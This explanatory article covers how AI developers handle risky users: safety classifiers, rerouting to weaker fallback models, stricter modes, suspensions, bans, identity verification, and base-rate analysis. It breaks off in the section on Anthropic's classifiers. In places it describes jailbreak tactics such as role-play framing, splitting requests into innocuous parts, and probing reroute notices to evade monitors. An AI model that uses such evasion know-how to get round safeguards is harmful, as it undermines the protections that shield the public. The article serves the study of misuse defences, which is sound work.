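# Restricting or rerouting risky users of AI systems: account suspension and safer model variants

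## The options for dealing with a risky user or request

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), try to keep those models from helping anyone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Their oldest method is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also delay an answer while a second system checks it, withhold it, have a different model write it, put the user's account under tighter rules, suspend the account for a week, or ban it permanently. Some of these measures date back to the time of GPT-4, when Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* listed warnings, temporarily reduced access and bans as responses to repeated misuse. Handing a request to another model and tightening the rules for a single account are newer.

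### Why refusal alone falls short

Users can jailbreak models, which means using a prompt or other method to get help the model should refuse. Early jailbreaks were simple. Clifford mentions people who disguised a request as a script for a play or asked in another language. GPT-4 was jailbroken within 24 hours of its release, even though OpenAI had spent six months on safety work.

Training has improved a lot since then. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI fills its fixed jailbreak tests with prompts designed to break earlier models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The newer model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. An attacker can also keep trying,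 and a model with access only to the current conversation has no record of the same person's earlier failed attempts.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. It also found that experts are taking longer to discover a jailbreak for some models. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it knew of no universal jailbreak for its Claude Fable 5 model at that point, but that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model.

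Even a model that nobody could jailbreak would face the problem of dual-use requests, which serve legitimate work but could also serve an attack. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives live vaccines as the most obvious case, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may therefore type the same question word for word, and training a model on the wording of requests won't teach it to tell them apart.

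According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), the developer lacks trustworthy information about who is asking and why. Asking the user doesn't provide it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that refusal training is weak against jailbreaks that pose as legitimate requests. Sometimes even an honest answer would mislead the developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

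### Spotting a risky request, and getting it wrong

Most of the measures start with a safety classifier, an automated system (often a smaller AI model) that checks whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted area. For example, it might flag a question about modifying a virus but allow one about flu symptoms.

Suppose a service uses a classifier to flag dangerous requests, and it receives one million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are dangerous, is then 1 in 10,000. If the classifier flags 90 of those 100, its recall, the share of dangerous requests that it flags, is 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives, such as an attacker's question that looks like homework. If it also flags 1% of the harmless requests, it produces 9,999 false positives, such as a nursing student's question about how a vaccine works. Its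 precision, the share of flagged requests that are dangerous, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

Because dangerous requests are so rare, more than 99 out of 100 flags can be mistakes even when the classifier seems quite accurate. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with a flag. Delaying 9,999 harmless answers by a few seconds is a minor inconvenience, but banning everyone who asked would do great harm.

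Developers also accept some false positives so that fewer dangerous requests get through. They give the classifier a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a margin so wide that it caught almost every biology question, and narrowed it in August 2026.

### From a delay to a ban

Request-level measures apply to one request, and account-level measures apply to everything an account sends. The table runs from mild to severe.

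| Measure | Level | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check | Request, sometimes a whole account | A slower answer, sometimes with a notice |
| Blocked answer | Request | An error, or a message in place of the answer |
| Rerouting | Usually request | An answer from a different model, normally with a notice |
| Stricter mode | Account | More refusals from the same model |
| Loss of one model | Account | Errors from that model, while others still work |
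| Suspension | Account | No access to the service for a limited time |
| Ban | Account | No access, permanently |

For businesses and programmers who use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for building a model into other software, the first step is to delay the answer while OpenAI runs further checks. The answer starts to appear only if it passes the checks. Otherwise, the request stops and the user sees no text.

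Rerouting means sending a flagged request to a fallback model instead of the one the user chose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it defended rerouting by arguing that an answer from a somewhat weaker model is a far better experience than a refusal. Its apps notify the user and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users can turn rerouting off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning instead of rerouting them.

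Rerouting can also apply to a whole account. OpenAI used account-level checks when it introduced rerouting in Codex, its coding tool. Affected users could regain the stronger model through trusted access, which loosens restrictions for people whose identity and work the company has verified. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* sets out a plan to move to request-level checks in most cases, because verification doesn't suit everyone.

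A fallback model can be safer because it is less capable, which makes it worse at the dangerous task even if its training data included hazardous material. It can also be safer because the developer removed hazardous material from its training data, in which case it may be strong in general but lack that particular knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic both justify the fallback models described here by their lower capability.

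In stricter mode, the user keeps the same model, but it refuses more readily. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its threshold for refusing can change for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the result as more conservative treatment of a broader range of dual-use risks. Neither that document nor *Path to Astra* mentions notifying the user, who may notice only that the model is less helpful to them than to a colleague.

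The more severe measures can affect many people at once, because a company may have thousands of customers who all reach the model through its single API account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* therefore encourages such companies to attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each end user's requests. OpenAI can then cut off one person, after human review and warnings. If requests lack the identifier, one customer's activity may cause the whole organisation to lose access to the models concerned. These losses are temporary, and an organisation that can't wait out the seven-day period can appeal.

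### One virology question, asked once and asked ten times

Suppose someone asks a model how changes in a virus's surface protein help it escape antibodies. A vaccine developer needs the answer to prepare for new strains, but an attacker might want it in order to defeat the vaccine. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* places viral surface proteins in its highest risk category and would require a biosafety certificate before a model discussed them.

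If the person asks Claude Fable 5.2 the question, the classifier will probably flag it, since virology is on Anthropic's list of dual-use subjects. The system then reruns the question on Claude Opus 5, and the conversation stays on an Opus model until the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that dual-use virology questions also fall back from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. If the user starts with Opus 5, biology questions don't trigger a fallback, but that model's own safeguards may still block the request.

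On GPT-5.6, the question may trigger an extra check instead. OpenAI's original help article describes a message that the request "requires additional safety checks", with an offer to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI says that this control won't switch models silently, so the user decides whether to retry. If the request fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Both the original article and *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later and shorter version, say that a notice does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

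Under Anthropic's published rules for rerouting, an account's tenth question of this kind is treated much like its first. (Ten is arbitrary, as OpenAI's help article gives no threshold.) However, the classifier reads the whole conversation, so an earlier virology question can trigger another fallback even when the latest message is innocent. Anthropic is also working to factor in "a range of account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5, which would make the account's history matter.

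OpenAI's measures change more when a user repeats risky requests. Under the GPT-5.6 rules, a high volume of potentially risky biology requests could trigger extra checks on every request the account sent to the Sol and Terra models, which might slow even a question about a tax form. OpenAI described these account-level checks as temporary, though new risky activity could extend them. The later version of the article no longer mentions them, so it is unclear whether they still operate in that form. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could place an account it had come to regard as high risk in a stricter mode, where the model might decline a virology question that it would answer for someone else.

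The consequences go further in the API, where an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email from OpenAI. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. When OpenAI is highly confident that an individual end user broke its policies, it blocks that person's safety identifier completely. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock identifiers, so the block is close to a ban in practice.

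The question could also lead to a ban on the user's account. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had banned the accounts of working scientists, including virologists, while stating explicitly that it was not asserting they intended harm. Those users had also evaded its regional restrictions, so their questions were not the only reason for the bans. The example is difficult because a real vaccine researcher may well ask ten such questions in a morning, and a careful attacker can spread them over ten accounts.

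### How the measures arrived

In June 2025, OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach the high-risk class for biological weapons under its own safety framework (Fortune, 2025). It released GPT-5 later that year, with API checks that can lead to loss of access to a model. In February 2026, OpenAI added rerouting to Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, sending high-risk cybersecurity traffic to the older GPT-5.2. It opened the verification route alongside this with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), dated 5 February. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with rerouting to Opus 4.8, which it said affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Three days later, it withdrew the model from all users because a US export order barred foreign nationals from using it and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on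 3 September 2026 with a stricter mode for accounts judged risky.

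## The theoretical case for restricting users as well as training refusals

In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a developer could prevent the worst misuse of its models even if attackers could still jailbreak them. Their argument assumes that a small team without top expertise would need hundreds of answers, possibly thousands, to build a biological weapon. If the developer relies only on refusals, the team can keep trying until it has the answers it needs, but if the developer also bans users, one detected question can end the project.

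### A separate service for biology

Under the proposal, the developer first removes material on virology and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms and their genes) from the training data, then tests the model to confirm that it contains little knowledge of biology. If no customer needs help with biology, the developer can stop there.

Some customers need the removed material, so the developer trains a version of the model on it and offers that version as a separate service. Users of this service must show identification, such as a passport. This makes it hard to open a second account after a ban, and it lets the police identify a user by name. The service also costs more, perhaps five times as much, which pays for the checks and encourages people to use the ordinary model when they can.

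The developer still trains the biology model to refuse questions about bioterrorism, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris put more weight on monitoring. Several AI monitors check the questions and answers. Some receive only the question, others only the answer, and others a paraphrase or a version with random parts missing, so a trick that fools one monitor may not reach another intact. The monitors might also receive the user's earlier questions and stated reason for wanting access.

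Biology experts then read the exchanges that the monitors rate most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer bans the user permanently and refers them to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a permanent ban.

The developer could treat less certain cases more mildly. It could reroute a suspicious question to a weaker model that can't help much with a weapon, or pause a user who has many exchanges waiting for review. Rerouting doesn't take an expert's time, so the developer could reroute or reject the most suspicious 2% of questions while sending only 0.2% to the experts.

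Before relying on this system, the developer would have several red teams (groups that play the attacker) try to defeat it. The teams would include specialists in both biology and language models. The system would pass if any team that asked roughly 50 varied bioterrorism questions was very likely to be detected.

### Why imperfect monitors could be enough

Suppose the experts can read only 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and that monitors set to flag that share catch 5% of a skilled attacker's questions. An attacker who needs 100 answers must escape detection 100 times in a row. The chance of that is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the developer catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

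The more attackers there are, the more likely it is that at least one succeeds by luck. If 200 people tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that the developer should base its response on the number of cases it sees. For example, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapons projects that used the model, the developer would shut the service down or pay for much stricter monitoring.

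A more serious problem is that the monitors are AI models too, so attackers may be able to jailbreak them. The 99.4% figure was calculated as if each question had an independent chance of being detected, but an attacker who finds a way to disguise questions from every monitor can use it 100 times. Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that such a disguise would be very hard to find without practice, because the attacker has to fool the main model and all the monitors, and each failure risks a ban and a criminal investigation. Attackers can practise on models that anyone can download, but they can't be sure that a trick works on the real system until they try it there.

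This reply works better for bans than for rerouting. When a service tells users it has switched models, as Anthropic's does, an attacker learns which wording the classifier caught and can try another. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that rerouting allows some of this trial and error, and suggest that the developer look for people doing it and ban them.

The argument also weakens if an attacker needs only a few answers. With the same monitors, the developer would catch only 40% of attackers who needed ten answers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubted that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, though they said that disagreement about the argument might depend on this point. The assumption that attackers need many answers gets harder to defend as models improve, because a better model can give more help in each answer.

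### Why cybercrime needs different rules

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that unless a model is far better than the thousands of people who already hack for pay, it does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. The damage then depends on the total amount of help that criminals get. They estimate that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million if no more than 100,000 criminal queries got through, or about $1,000 per query. In biology, a few hundred queries could be too many.

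The developer can therefore tolerate more failures, but it also has fewer tools. It can remove virology from a model and still have a useful product, whereas Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the main model will probably be capable of cybercrime whatever the developer does. The developer then can't confine the dangerous capability to a separate service that requires a passport check, so its safeguards have to cover every customer. Cheap monitors would check every query, more expensive ones would check a sample and anything suspicious, and people would review perhaps one query in 10,000.

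Without identity checks, a banned user can come back under another name. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that the developer estimate the total damage and require identification if the damage grows too large. They also suggest that the developer tell customers not to expect privacy when they use powerful models.

Failures in the cybercrime case are tolerable only while models stay close to human skill. If a model could find a serious flaw in widely used software after a few queries, cybercrime would be much more like the biology case.

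### Wybitul's proposal to verify users

Monitors and human reviewers still face the problem of dual-use requests. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul proposes collecting hard-to-fake facts about the user.

Wybitul is particularly concerned about attackers who break a dangerous request into ordinary-looking parts. A model may refuse to explain how to help a virus avoid the immune system, but still answer a series of textbook questions that together provide much the same information. Refusing all the textbook questions would stop the attacker, but it would also block students and vaccine researchers who ask them for legitimate reasons.

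Under the proposal, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each one. Basic biology stays open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, require an identity check that costs less than $2 per user, and the riskiest topics require a professional certificate. The system classifies each answer and looks up whether the user has clearance. If the user lacks clearance and the classifier is confident that the answer is restricted, the system can refuse and explain which check the user needs to pass. If the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange and review the answer before sending it.

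For questions that models refuse today, verification can only help legitimate users, who can either accept the refusal as before or prove who they are. Requiring verification for questions that models currently answer would inconvenience some legitimate users. To estimate an upper limit on how many queries this would affect, Wybitul searched the topics of a million Claude conversations for words such as "virus" and "infect". Requiring verification for every question about the biology of pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. A virologist might face the check all day, while someone who uses Claude to write emails would never notice it.

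Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter limit in *BioTIER*, which sorts 542 test questions into three groups. Anyone should get answers to the safest group, and verified scientists should also get answers about dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering. The most dangerous group, which includes ways to get around the screening of DNA orders, would stay closed even to verified scientists, except for specially vetted biosecurity specialists who test models. A stolen or misused credential would then unlock less.

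### Stolen accounts, insiders and independent researchers

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists both stolen identities and insiders who abuse their access among the main threats to computer systems. A thief who takes over a verified account gets all its privileges. Strict identity checks may encourage account theft, because they make new accounts harder to open and existing ones more valuable.

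*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cybersecurity defenders better access to AI, suggests repeating the checks regularly and, for the riskiest models, allowing access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities. The developer can also watch for sudden changes in the topics of an account's requests. But Axelsson warns that an attacker may gradually train this kind of system to treat the attack as normal behaviour.

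Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the example of Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Ivins would presumably have passed a check of identity, employer and training. Righetti also assumes that biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience are about ten times as likely as people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to attempt an attack with an engineered virus.

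But these biologists have less to gain from AI. Righetti estimates that if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, the share of trained biologists who could make a virus would double from 20% to 40%. Among people with a bachelor's degree, a group more than a hundred times as large, the share would rise from 1% to 11%. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates together suggests that trained biologists would carry out only about a tenth of the additional attacks. A certificate requirement would therefore miss people like Ivins but restrict most of those AI would make newly dangerous.

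It would also restrict many people who have done nothing wrong. Under *Asymmetry by Design*, the developer might check an organisation's legal status and security practices, and run background checks on its staff, but a freelance security researcher has no organisation to check. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't offer the relevant certificates, and suggests manual approval in the meantime. Each developer would have to set its own standard for approval, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding system for verifying who gets access to AI models. Verification also links people's names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

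### When most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to attackers. Its monitoring system flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false positives, so if the developer banned every flagged account, about 11 in 12 bans would be mistakes.

Catching more attackers would barely change this. If the system flagged all 100, precision would rise from 8% to 9%. Reducing the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%. Axelsson found the same pattern in a hypothetical computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Existing classifiers can have the same problem. *SITO* (2026) tested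 a commercial text-safety service. If 1% of texts were harmful, only 18–36% of the service's flags would be correct in three of the six categories.

One solution is for the developer to wait for more evidence and act only after three independent flags. The chance that random error produces all three for the same innocent user is one in a billion, so these mistakes almost disappear. The system still catches about 73 of the 100 attackers, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73.

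Many false positives aren't random. Security professionals who test companies' defences ask about attacks every day. Suppose 1,000 of the users are security professionals, and each check has a 50% chance of flagging each of them. One in eight will be flagged three times, which adds 125 false positives. Precision is then 73 out of 198, or 37%.

If the developer waited for five flags, precision would rise to 65%, but it would catch only 59 attackers, and they would have more time to do harm before it acted. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* found in simulations that calculating how long to wait after a warning worked better than acting after a fixed number of strikes.

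Verification can help more than extra flags. If 900 of the 1,000 security professionals proved their occupation and the developer exempted them, the other 100 would add only 12 or 13 false positives. Precision after three flags would rise from 37% to 85%. The developer would still need to monitor the exempt accounts, since an attacker could steal one.

### Choosing between rerouting and suspension

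Whether 8% or 37% is high enough to justify action depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is malicious, *H* the harm that a malicious user would do, *r* the share of that harm that a measure prevents, and *C* its cost to a legitimate user. On average, the measure prevents *prH* of harm and imposes a cost of (1 − *p*)*C* on legitimate users. It is worth using when

*prH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*rH* + *C*).

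Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic model in which the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what treatment does for a sick patient, and the harm is what it does to a healthy one. Replacing the benefit with *rH* and the harm with *C* gives the formula above.

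Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 1,000, that rerouting prevents 60% of the harm but harms a legitimate user by 5, and that suspension prevents 90% but harms a legitimate user by 100. Rerouting is then worthwhile when *p* is above 5/605, or about 0.8%.

Suspension is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 10%, but the developer can also reroute the user. Compared with rerouting, suspension prevents an extra 300 of harm if the user is malicious and loses an extra 95 of benefit if they aren't. It is therefore better than rerouting only when *p* is above 95/395, or about 24%. The developer should reroute users with one flag, of whom 8% are malicious, and suspend those with three flags, of whom 37% are.

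However, the case for suspension depends heavily on the harm assigned to a wrongful suspension. If that harm is 200 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 24% to 39%, which is above the 37% for users with three flags, so rerouting becomes the better choice for them. The 37% is also an average across attackers and security professionals, whom a human reviewer could often tell apart. Reviewing the 198 accounts before suspending anyone would be a small burden compared with the harm of wrong decisions.

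The size of *H* matters even more. This table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Harm from a malicious user (*H*) | Reroute when *p* is above | Suspend when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 3.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

If *H* is 1,000,000, the developer should suspend everyone with a single flag, even though most of them are innocent. It should also reroute users it knows nothing about, because the base rate of 0.01% is already above the threshold for rerouting. If *H* is above about 3.2 million, it should suspend everyone, in effect withdrawing the model. When the potential harm is this large, it makes more sense to start all users on a model that can't do the dangerous task and open the stronger one only to people who pass the checks. Greenblatt and Shlegeris propose roughly this for biology.

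A developer may be able to choose with only a rough estimate of *H*. For users with one flag, for example, rerouting is the best option whenever *H* is between about 93 and 3,500. The choice is harder if *H* could be enormous. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it is 100 and a 1% chance that it is 1,000,000. The average is about 10,000, which lowers the threshold for suspension to about 3%. The decision then depends almost entirely on the unlikely case, which developers know least about.

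### The values that theory cannot supply

*p* may be far lower than in these examples, at least for the most extreme threats. Righetti estimates that people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering currently make about 0.03 attempts at an epidemic attack per million people per year. If a million of them had accounts and the monitoring system worked as well as the one above, only about one flag in 37,000 would be correct. The figure for cybercrime should be much higher, since many people already hack for a living. Both figures will change as attackers learn what triggers a flag.

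Estimates of *H* vary widely. Righetti calculates that AI coaching in laboratory work and attack planning, without further safeguards, might raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths per year, equivalent to about $100 billion. The 90% range for total expected deaths in that scenario is 1,200 to 305,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about a broader threat, any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's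 *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly after seeing the results of a trial of AI help with laboratory work. That trial dates from mid-2025, and models have improved since. All these figures describe the risk to society as a whole, so a developer would still have to work out how much of it to attribute to one flagged user.

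A developer could estimate *r* by treating a ban as a delay, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests. One red team measures how long it takes to jailbreak the model, and another how long it takes to get past the identity checks after a ban. An attacker who needs *n* answers and could use *Q* of them per day would take *n*/*Q* days without safeguards and *n*/*Q* + *E*(*n*) days with them, where *E*(*n*) is the time spent evading safeguards. Some attackers will give up before they finish. Righetti estimates that about half give up each time the effort doubles. If so, safeguards that stretched a six-month project to a year might stop about half of the people who would otherwise have completed it.

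Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say it is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause great harm. Expert forecasts don't isolate the effect of suspension. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert thought the annual risk would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but would fall back to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders. The 0.4% estimate reflects measures by both AI developers and DNA companies. A banned user can also switch to a competitor, and Marshall and colleagues warn that attackers could piece together answers from several models with different safeguards.

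Neither Greenblatt and Shlegeris nor Wybitul estimated *C*, and a single estimate might not mean much. A mistaken week-long suspension could leave a student with an evening of extra reading, but a small company whose product runs on the model could lose its customers. If the suspended user is developing a vaccine during an outbreak, people could die as a result.

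## How deployed systems decide which model answers

In January 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested rerouting suspicious questions to a weaker model. OpenAI added a version of this to its coding tool Codex two years later, and Anthropic has rerouted requests since it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Both companies explain their systems in help pages, developer documentation and system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

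These documents are the best evidence of what the companies intend their systems to do, but weaker evidence of what the systems actually do, because each company is describing its own product and withholds some details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, summarises a longer internal report and omits details that might help an attacker. The rules also change quickly. Biology questions flagged on Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8 at launch, but to Opus 5 by early August.

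### Codex: a topic check, then a risk category

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model at this level removes bottlenecks that currently limit large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but couldn't rule this out, so it added new safeguards.

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to centre a button on a web page. A fast classifier checks whether the text relates to cybersecurity and, because it doesn't, takes no further action. If the programmer instead asks Codex to search a company's servers for security flaws, the classifier passes the conversation to a second monitor, a language model that reasons about the content before classifying it. This monitor checks Codex's answers and its use of other software as well as the user's request.

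OpenAI set the first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. Up to a tenth could therefore skip the second monitor completely.

The second monitor sorts what it receives into categories of risk:

- **Low-risk dual use** is legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly help an attacker.
- **High-risk dual use** includes complex ways of exploiting software flaws, scanning for flaws on a large scale, and letting the model hunt for them by itself. It stops short of theft or damage.
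- **Harmful actions** are unauthorised or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or writing working malware.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful ones. For high-risk dual-use requests, the model should give as much help as it can without the risky details. OpenAI also used the monitor's results to send "some high-risk traffic" to the older GPT-5.2.

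It is unclear which high-risk requests this covered. OpenAI wrote that logged-in users would have the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities by default, and that only frequent users would need to verify their identity. But it described the monitor as blocking high-risk dual-use content. A security professional couldn't have told from these statements whether a particular request would get a full answer, a partial answer, an answer from GPT-5.2 or no answer.

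OpenAI also used the monitor's results to build a risk record for each account. It had concluded that the most serious cyberattacks are long campaigns, which are easier to recognise as a whole than from any single step. For example, a user might scan a network on Monday and ask about password storage on Tuesday, and each request might look innocent by itself. OpenAI therefore gave accounts strikes and had experts review the more worrying accounts.

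Codex initially rerouted whole accounts, so a flagged account apparently got GPT-5.2 for everything, including work unrelated to security. A developer flagged for testing the security of their own login page would presumably also have got this older model for tasks like centring a button.

Some of these users may not have known they were rerouted, because when OpenAI published its explanation, only the newest test version of Codex's command-line tool showed a rerouting notice. OpenAI promised to add notices to the other versions within days.

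OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in the design. An attacker could break a campaign into steps that each count as low risk. Experts sometimes disagree about how to categorize borderline cases. False positives annoy users and also give reviewers more to read, which delays the discovery of real attackers.

### GPT-5.6: a delay instead of a switch

When a request to Sol or Terra, the larger versions of GPT-5.6, looks suspicious, OpenAI delays the answer for an extra check. It doesn't reroute the request, but lets the user decide whether to retry on the smaller Luna.

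The delay probably comes from a type of safety classifier that OpenAI introduced with Sol and Terra. As a model writes, it computes large sets of numbers called activations, and certain patterns in them can indicate that harmful content is coming. According to OpenAI, the classifier pauses the text when it detects these patterns. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each one.

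This is better for legitimate users than the Codex design. When the second check corrects a false positive, they wait briefly but still get the stronger model's answer. In Codex, the same mistake could have left them with GPT-5.2 until they verified their identity.

The option to retry on Luna is harder to assess. OpenAI says that Luna doesn't use the extra checks, so a user whose request has just raised suspicion can move to a model with one fewer safeguard. This makes sense if Luna is too weak to give much dangerous help, and OpenAI says its other safeguards still apply. But a smaller model isn't necessarily safe, and OpenAI treats the next version, GPT-6 Luna, as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biology.

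OpenAI also planned to apply its account-level extra checks across both Codex and ChatGPT, so security work in one could slow down unrelated questions in the other. Users could report a mistaken check, but doing so wouldn't immediately lift the checks on their account.

### Anthropic: a fallback model for each subject

Anthropic reroutes individual requests, and the fallback model depends on the request's subject. This table combines Anthropic's published rules for its Fable models, the most capable ones it offers to the general public, with the rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

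| Model the user chose | Subject | What triggers rerouting | Fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | Cybersecurity | Offensive techniques, such as building malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | Biology | Many dual-use questions, including virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2 | Developing advanced AI models | A narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips | Opus 5 |
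| Opus 5.5 | Cybersecurity | Higher-risk offensive work, such as writing exploits or penetration testing | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology | Dual-use questions in areas such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Developing advanced AI models | A small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Cybersecurity | Same as Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Biology, developing advanced AI models | Nothing | None needed |
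| All of the above | The model's hidden reasoning | Attempts to extract it | None; the request is blocked |

The fallback model has to be weak enough in the relevant subject to limit the risk. Anthropic lets Opus 5 take over biology questions from Fable 5 because Opus 5 is less capable at long, real-world research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Opus 5 is apparently too capable to take over offensive cybersecurity requests, because requests of that kind sent to Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8 instead.

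Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its smaller models. It gave Sonnet 5 roughly the same cybersecurity safeguards as Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it found Sonnet 5 far less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic offers to selected partners with fewer safeguards. The newer Sonnet 5.5 can fall back to Sonnet 5.

Some of these rules serve purposes other than preventing attacks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes the category for AI development as covering help with "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The block on extracting hidden reasoning also protects Anthropic's own work, because a competitor could use that reasoning to train a model that imitates Claude. Users can still ask Claude why it did something, but not to write out its full reasoning word for word.

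### What happens when a request falls back

Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected apps and stored memories about the user. Someone who asks Fable to summarise a folder of documents might therefore get an answer from Opus 5 if one of them is a virology paper.

Users of Anthropic's apps who switch back to the original model after a fallback may soon trigger another, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first. Editing the message may not help if a file or search result triggered the fallback.

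Companies that build Claude into their own software through the API have to set up rerouting themselves. Otherwise, their software receives a refusal. The refusal has the same status code as a successful response, so a company that monitors only error codes might not notice that its customers aren't getting answers.

Programmers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model according to the subject, or list up to three models to try in order. After a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. The system recognises the conversation by a digital fingerprint, without storing the messages.

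If the classifier intervenes while an answer is appearing on screen, the fallback model continues from the text already written. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal instead. A program that starts additional AI agents must set up a fallback for each one, because they don't inherit the setting. Two companies offering "Claude Fable 5" could thus give their customers quite different experiences, even though Anthropic's classifiers treat their requests identically.

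### How Anthropic's classifiers draw the line

Anthropic starts from a written set of rules, called a constitution, that describes what a classifier should allow and what it should flag. It creates training examples from these rules and trains the classifier on them.

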